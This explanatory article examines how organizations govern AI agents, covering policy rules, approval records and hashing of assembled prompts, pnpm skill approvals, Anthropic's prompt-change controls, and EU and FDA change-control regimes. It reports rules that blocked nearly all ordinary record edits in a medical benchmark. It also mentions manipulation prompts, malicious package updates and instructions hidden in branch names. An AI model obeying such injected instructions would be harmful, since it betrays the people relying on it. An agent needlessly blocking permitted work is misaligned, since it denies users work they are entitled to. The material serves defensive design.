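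Reviewers can catch many of these errors by approving specific cases along with each rule. For the refund rule, they could write down the right decision for $499, $500 and $501, and the $500 case would expose the error. A solver can help choose the cases. If a requirement has two plausible readings, the solver can find a request on which they differ, and the reviewer can decide the right outcome.

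Some requirements are too vague for this. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS article, gives the example of an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Sapien lets a rule pass such a question to a language model. That may be the most practical option, but the team can then do no more than test that part of the rule.

### Rules that block useful work

Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a set of tasks involving electronic medical records. Some runs had ordinary tasks, and others had prompts designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. The table covers only runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

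| Tools available to the agent | Ordinary runs blocked | Manipulated runs blocked |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Plain web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| A separate tool for each kind of request | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| The same tools with the 23 handwritten rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs, so they were hardly better than a rule that bans all changes to records. The researchers present the high block rates as a sign of good coverage, but they didn't measure how much useful work the agents could still do.

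Some of the blocks may be correct under the policy. The two rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing a record. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so its tasks may give the agent no way to do either. Because the runs were recordings, the agents also couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. The test therefore probably exaggerates how much the rules would obstruct a working agent, but it gives no evidence that an agent could still be useful under them.

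Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections entirely if the rules are too strict. A team can reduce that risk by trying out the rules first. AgentCore can record a history rule's decisions without enforcing them. After a week or two, the team can check how many of the calls the rule would have blocked were legitimate. It also needs to test the rule on calls that should be blocked, since a rule that never blocks anything would cause no complaints.

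More precise rules also help. A ban on all sending after any private read would stop an agent from emailing a harmless report later in the day. Tether's labels let the agent send data that doesn't come from the private file, although they can't track information that the model has read and paraphrased.

### Reviewers who can't read the rules

AWS believes that auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar rule for bulk discounts, but it reports no test of this. Its own example of the longer exception shows how easily a reader can think a short rule does the opposite of what it does. Dogwood rules can be much harder to read. The rule that limits total transfers combines a logical quantifier with a sum over points in time, and few compliance officers could check it.

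Reviewers could approve a plain statement of each limit, with a table of sample requests and decisions, instead of reading the code. Whenever somebody changes a rule, they could receive a list of newly allowed requests. A specialist would still have to confirm that the code matches the statement. If a language model wrote both the rule and its plain-language explanation, the specialist should check them separately, because the model could have made the same mistake in both.

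A team can also test whether its reviewers understand what they are approving. It could show them twenty requests, including some close to the limits, and ask them to predict the gateway's decisions. A reviewer who gets nearly all of them right understands the limits well enough to approve them, even if they can't write Cedar.

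## Keeping an approval tied to what runs

A reviewer approves the modules, harness and model that exist at the time. Any of these can change afterwards, and the agent may then run on something the reviewer never considered.

### How an approval goes out of date

The simplest way for an approval to become outdated is for someone to edit a module, such as by releasing a new version of a skill. A harness change can have the same effect without any edit to a module, as when deprecated instructions returned to Grok's prompt. The operator of a remote tool server can also send the agent new guidance at any time.

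A change to the model or its settings can alter the agent's behavior even if the text stays the same. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the new default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. An organization that had tested its instructions in February could have found the text unchanged after March 4, even though its test results came from a different effort setting.

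A change to one component can also make another worse. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patient data, which improves its accuracy. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the second system was tested, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody changed it. Skills that use one another's output have the same weakness.

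Instructions can go out of date even when nobody changes them. Osmani (2026) argues in *Audit your Agent files* that an agent's configuration has a half-life, because models, harnesses and codebases change while old instructions stay in place. Every few weeks, Osmani audits the instructions with Claude Code's `/doctor` command, and he reviews the agent's memory separately. A team therefore needs to schedule its next review as well as detect changes.

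### What an approval can cover

An approval needs some way to identify what the reviewer approved. The choice determines which later changes need a new approval.

| The approval names | What it covers | What can change without a new approval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A module's name | Every version of the module | All of its text |
| A version number | One release | The contents, if the publisher can replace them |
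| A hash of the contents | One exact text | The other modules in the context, and the model |
| The assembly rules, with a hash of each module | Every combination the rules allow | Memory, text from tool servers, and the model |
| The assembled text | One complete prompt | Anything the harness adds later, and the model |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and with a modern hashing method, nobody can realistically construct a second file that has the same code.

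A version number is weaker evidence of what a file contains than a hash is. pnpm, a program that installs the code packages a JavaScript project depends on, supports registries that can replace a release's contents while keeping its name and version number. For example, two different sets of files could both be published as version 4.17.21 of `lodash`. pnpm records the hash of the one it selects in the project's lockfile, which lists the exact dependencies. Since version 11.4, it has by default refused to install a package whose contents don't match the recorded hash.

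A hash also changes with any edit, whether the edit corrects a spelling mistake or deletes a safety rule. Claude Code's assembled prompt includes details such as the date and the working directory, so a simple hash of the whole prompt would change every day.

Approving the assembly rules is often a good compromise, because one approval covers many texts and a team can work out what each edit affects. In the ten-setting example, the exploration section appears in 96 of the 336 texts, so editing it leaves the other 240 unchanged. If someone edits one section of the full April 2026 prompt, a reviewer has to reconsider at most 27 of the 378 pairs of sections, which takes less than an hour at two minutes per pair. This only works if the original approval included an analysis of how the sections affect one another.

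None of these options identifies the model. Customers who use a model through a provider's service can't hash it, so they have to record the model name and effort setting and trust the provider to report them correctly.

### One approval for every later version

In 2026, pnpm started installing skills as well as code. According to pnpm's *Agent Skills*, version 12.11.0 looks for skills in a project's direct dependencies and lists those awaiting approval. A developer runs `pnpm approve` to decide, and pnpm records the decision in a settings file. It then links the approved skills into the folder where the agent looks for them. A package's skills stay out of that folder until someone approves the package.

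However, "an approval covers every skill of the package, in every later version." For example, approving the skills of the database tool `drizzle-kit` also permits any skills its developers release next year.

A package's skill often explains how to use the package, so the two should change together. If a release renames a command, the new skill can give the new name immediately. If approvals were tied to hashes, the agent would have no skill or an outdated one until somebody approved the new text. A project with 30 such packages, each updated monthly, could produce 30 approval requests a month. Reviewers might give them less and less attention, as the testers did with permission prompts.

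A later release can contain instructions nobody on the team has read. The approval also covers scripts and skills added after the developer gave it. Anyone who gains control of the package could use it to send instructions to many agents. This threat is realistic. pnpm's maintainers cited several recent attacks on popular packages when they introduced a setting that delays the installation of new releases. They said that in most such cases the malicious version disappears from the registry within an hour. A delay therefore protects well against attacks that other people notice quickly, but it does little about a badly worded instruction from an honest package author, which could stay in a package for months.

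The lockfile offers some protection, because the skill's text normally changes only when somebody updates the package. But a colleague who reviews that update may see only a new version number and hash, because pnpm sets git to ignore the linked skills and teams normally keep the installed packages out of version control too. To read the changed instructions, the reviewer has to look them up separately.

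Version 12.18.0 added approval of individual skills, so a team can accept one skill from a package without accepting the rest. That should help with unexpected new skills, but a skill's name still doesn't identify its text.

pnpm's rules for build scripts, which are programs that run during installation, illustrate the same trade-off. Version 10.19 let users restrict an approval to particular versions. A later update went the other way: as Kochan, in *pnpm 11.11-11.14*, explains, a team can approve a git repository without naming a particular commit, so its scripts keep running after each change. Since version 12.4.0, a team can even record a decision before it installs the package.

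A team could keep approvals by name but ask for a new one when an update is more likely to matter. The industry site NHIMG recommends rechecking a skill whenever it changes the agent's tools, access or target systems. This would avoid most requests about spelling corrections, but it would miss an update that only deletes the instruction to ask before removing files. A team should therefore also ask for a new approval after any edit to a critical module.

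### A working record

A team can find out whether its approvals still apply by recording what the agent runs on. The record could work like this:

1. **List the modules.** For each one, the team notes the inclusion condition, source, hash, owner and date of the last review. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends a similar list for skills, which also includes the tools and data each skill may use.
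2. **Log each run.** The harness records which modules entered the context, in what order and at what point. It also records its own version, the model, the effort setting and the connected tool servers.
3. **Hash the assembled text.** The harness first replaces details such as the date with placeholders. It calculates a new hash whenever it adds instructions during the run.
4. **Compare the hash with the approved and tested texts.** This should happen before each call to the model, so that the harness can still act on the result.
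5. **Decide how to proceed.** If the text is unfamiliar, the harness asks a person or restricts what the agent can do.

The harness should also save the full text the first time each hash occurs, because nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash. The team needs to choose carefully which values to replace with placeholders. A date has a fixed format, but an outsider might be able to choose the name of a git branch. If the harness replaced branch names too, an instruction hidden in one would not change the hash.

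The right response depends on what is unfamiliar about the text.

| What the comparison finds | Possible response |
| :- | :- |
| A text the team has tested and approved | Run normally |
| Approved modules in an untested combination, with no critical module | Run normally and add the combination to the next tests |
| An untested combination that includes a critical module | Restrict the agent until a person has looked at it |
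| A module that has changed since its approval | Use the last approved version and ask its owner to review the change |
| A module from an unknown source | Leave it out and ask a person |
| A new model or effort setting | Repeat the tests before normal use |

In restricted mode, the agent might be able to read project files but not change anything or send data. Software has to enforce this, for example by running the agent under a separate identity with fewer permissions. If a module has changed, using an approved version is usually safer than leaving the module out, because the module may contain a safeguard.

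The log can also show how often people will have to deal with unfamiliar texts. A standard estimate, the Good–Turing formula, uses the configurations that have occurred exactly once:

probability that the next run has a new configuration ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of logged runs and *n*₁ the number of configurations that occurred once. If 1,000 runs include 20 such configurations, about 2% of future runs will use a configuration not in the log. A company with 10,000 runs a month would have roughly 200 such cases, a lot for one reviewer but manageable if most involve no critical module. The estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so it no longer holds after a major update.

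### Which parts existing tools provide

The first step needs only Git and a simple table. Trent advises installing each skill from a specific commit or hash and giving it a named owner and a reviewer other than its author. Trent considers this enough for a single team with fewer than ten skills. The article also estimates that most teams get 80% of the value without new infrastructure, but gives no data for that figure.

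Larger organizations can buy or install tools that provide more of the record. The tools Trent describes include SkillReg, a registry that blocks changes to published releases and scans new ones for problems such as destructive commands. StepSecurity's Dev Machine Guard finds skills on developers' computers and shows which agents can load them, which helps a company discover skills that nobody submitted for approval. Other scanners use logs to report which skills an agent used. Claude Code's managed settings can block skills that aren't on an approved list.

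None of the tools on Trent's list hashes the assembled text or compares a run's combination of modules with the combinations that were tested. Nous Research stores complete prompts for Hermes, but only for nine standard set-ups. A team that uses an open-source harness such as OPENDEV could hash the text right after the step that joins the modules. A team that uses a closed product would need the vendor to expose the text, or would have to intercept it on the way to the model. Mason captured what Claude Code sent in 49 sessions, so interception can work.

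### Anthropic's controls on prompt changes

A vendor can catch some problems before a changed prompt reaches customers. After the caching bug and the length limit had hurt Claude Code's quality, Anthropic announced several controls in April 2026:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.
- It will continue its ablations, in which it removes individual lines and measures the effect.
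- It has built new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- If a change could make the agent less capable, it will add a waiting period, further evaluations and a gradual rollout.

Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. Some staff had been using a version for testing new features, so their experience partly reflected a different program from the one customers ran.

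Ablations are useful but hard to interpret. Removing each of 28 sections on three models would take 84 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about four of these would look significant even if no section had any effect. Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of duplicated rules. If two lines require the agent to run the tests, removing either may make no difference, so both might wrongly seem unnecessary.

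A gradual rollout lets Anthropic compare users who have the new prompt with users who still have the old one. That should help it distinguish real complaints about quality from normal variation in feedback, which it struggled to do in the spring. But a gradual rollout also makes a customer's approval harder to maintain, because two people with the same settings may temporarily receive different text. A version number may not be enough to identify that text, so the customer's record needs to include the text from each session.

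These controls are clearly better than testing a prompt change with a narrow set of evaluations. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how large a drop would stop a release, and the company's evaluations can't include every customer's project files and skills.

### Pre-determined changes under the EU AI Act

Regulators face a similar problem with products that change after approval. Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

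Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn while in use. A change to such a system isn't substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules also changed Article 43, but the Commission's website still shows the older text.

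An agent that saves notes for later sessions arguably counts as a system that continues to learn, while a harness that selects modules by fixed rules probably doesn't. The provider may not need the exception, though, because a configuration that the initial assessment covered isn't an unforeseen change. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make that assessment. A broad one requires more work at the start but should lead to fewer reassessments later.

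CERRE lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that could affect compliance. Customers can make such changes too. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses the vendor's own settings to lower the score that job applicants need to be shortlisted, which may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. Under the Act, a customer who substantially modifies a system is treated as the provider of the modified system and takes on all of a provider's duties. An organization that adds its own skills to a high-risk agent would have to consider whether this applies to it. The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is still unclear, and CERRE recommends that regulators publish examples of both.

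### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure. Under a 2022 law, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes what each part should contain. The last column below lists a suggested equivalent for an agent.

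| Part of the plan | Contents for a medical device | Possible equivalent for an agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Description of modifications | Specific, limited and verifiable changes, and whether each is automatic or manual, and global or local | The team may reword its reporting skills but may not give them new tools |
| Modification protocol | Procedures for data, retraining, testing, release and rollback, with criteria the new version must meet | Set tests for each edited skill, a required pass rate, and a way to restore the old text |
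| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | An analysis of each skill alone and with the modules that can appear beside it |

If a change is on the list and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly, it only has to document the change. Otherwise it usually needs a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorized plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

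The FDA's examples show how narrow such a plan is. Under a plan, a manufacturer could retrain a patient monitor to produce fewer false alarms, but couldn't claim that the monitor makes a new kind of prediction. The manufacturer of an app that examines skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but would need a new submission to add heat imaging or offer the app directly to patients.

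The FDA finalized its AI guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. It also published draft guidance for medical devices in general, which its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed among the documents to finalize that year. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

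The FDA's approach to devices built on generative AI, the kind most similar to agents, is less settled. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on them in August. The paper received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### How far the comparison holds

Change control plans are a good template for a team that edits its modules deliberately and tests each new version before release. Their requirement to assess changes in combination is especially relevant, because two edits that are harmless alone can cause problems together. The plans also require the device to be safe without the changes. An agent should likewise be safe when the model doesn't load an optional skill.

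Under US law, a manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. Brown and Szewczyk add that a later version can be used once the FDA has cleared that version itself.

Agent teams could use a similar rule to prevent gradual decline, comparing each new version with the one the reviewer approved. Suppose a plan instead allows any edit that lowers the agent's success rate by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After ten edits, the success rate could be ten points lower than the approved version's, although every edit met the limit.

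The comparison with device updates is weaker for combinations that arise only when a session starts. A device manufacturer can test an update before anyone uses it, and even an automatic update has to follow the plan's validation procedure. An agent's harness can't run hundreds of test tasks each time a user connects a new tool or the model loads another skill. The team has to test a sample of combinations beforehand and restrict the agent when it encounters one too different from those tested.

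Plans also depend on a clear purpose and measurable results. A manufacturer can count a patient monitor's false alarms, but no single number describes how well a general coding agent works. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment tied to a defined purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a change. An agent that only processes refunds would be much easier to fit into such a plan.

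The largest difference is who controls the changes. A device manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, but an agent's context can combine text from the vendor, package developers, tool operators, users and the model itself. Anthropic can test its own prompt without knowing what a customer's skills contain, and the customer can test those skills but may not learn that Anthropic has changed the prompt around them. A customer could ask its vendor for advance notice of prompt changes and the option to stay on the old prompt until it finishes its own tests.
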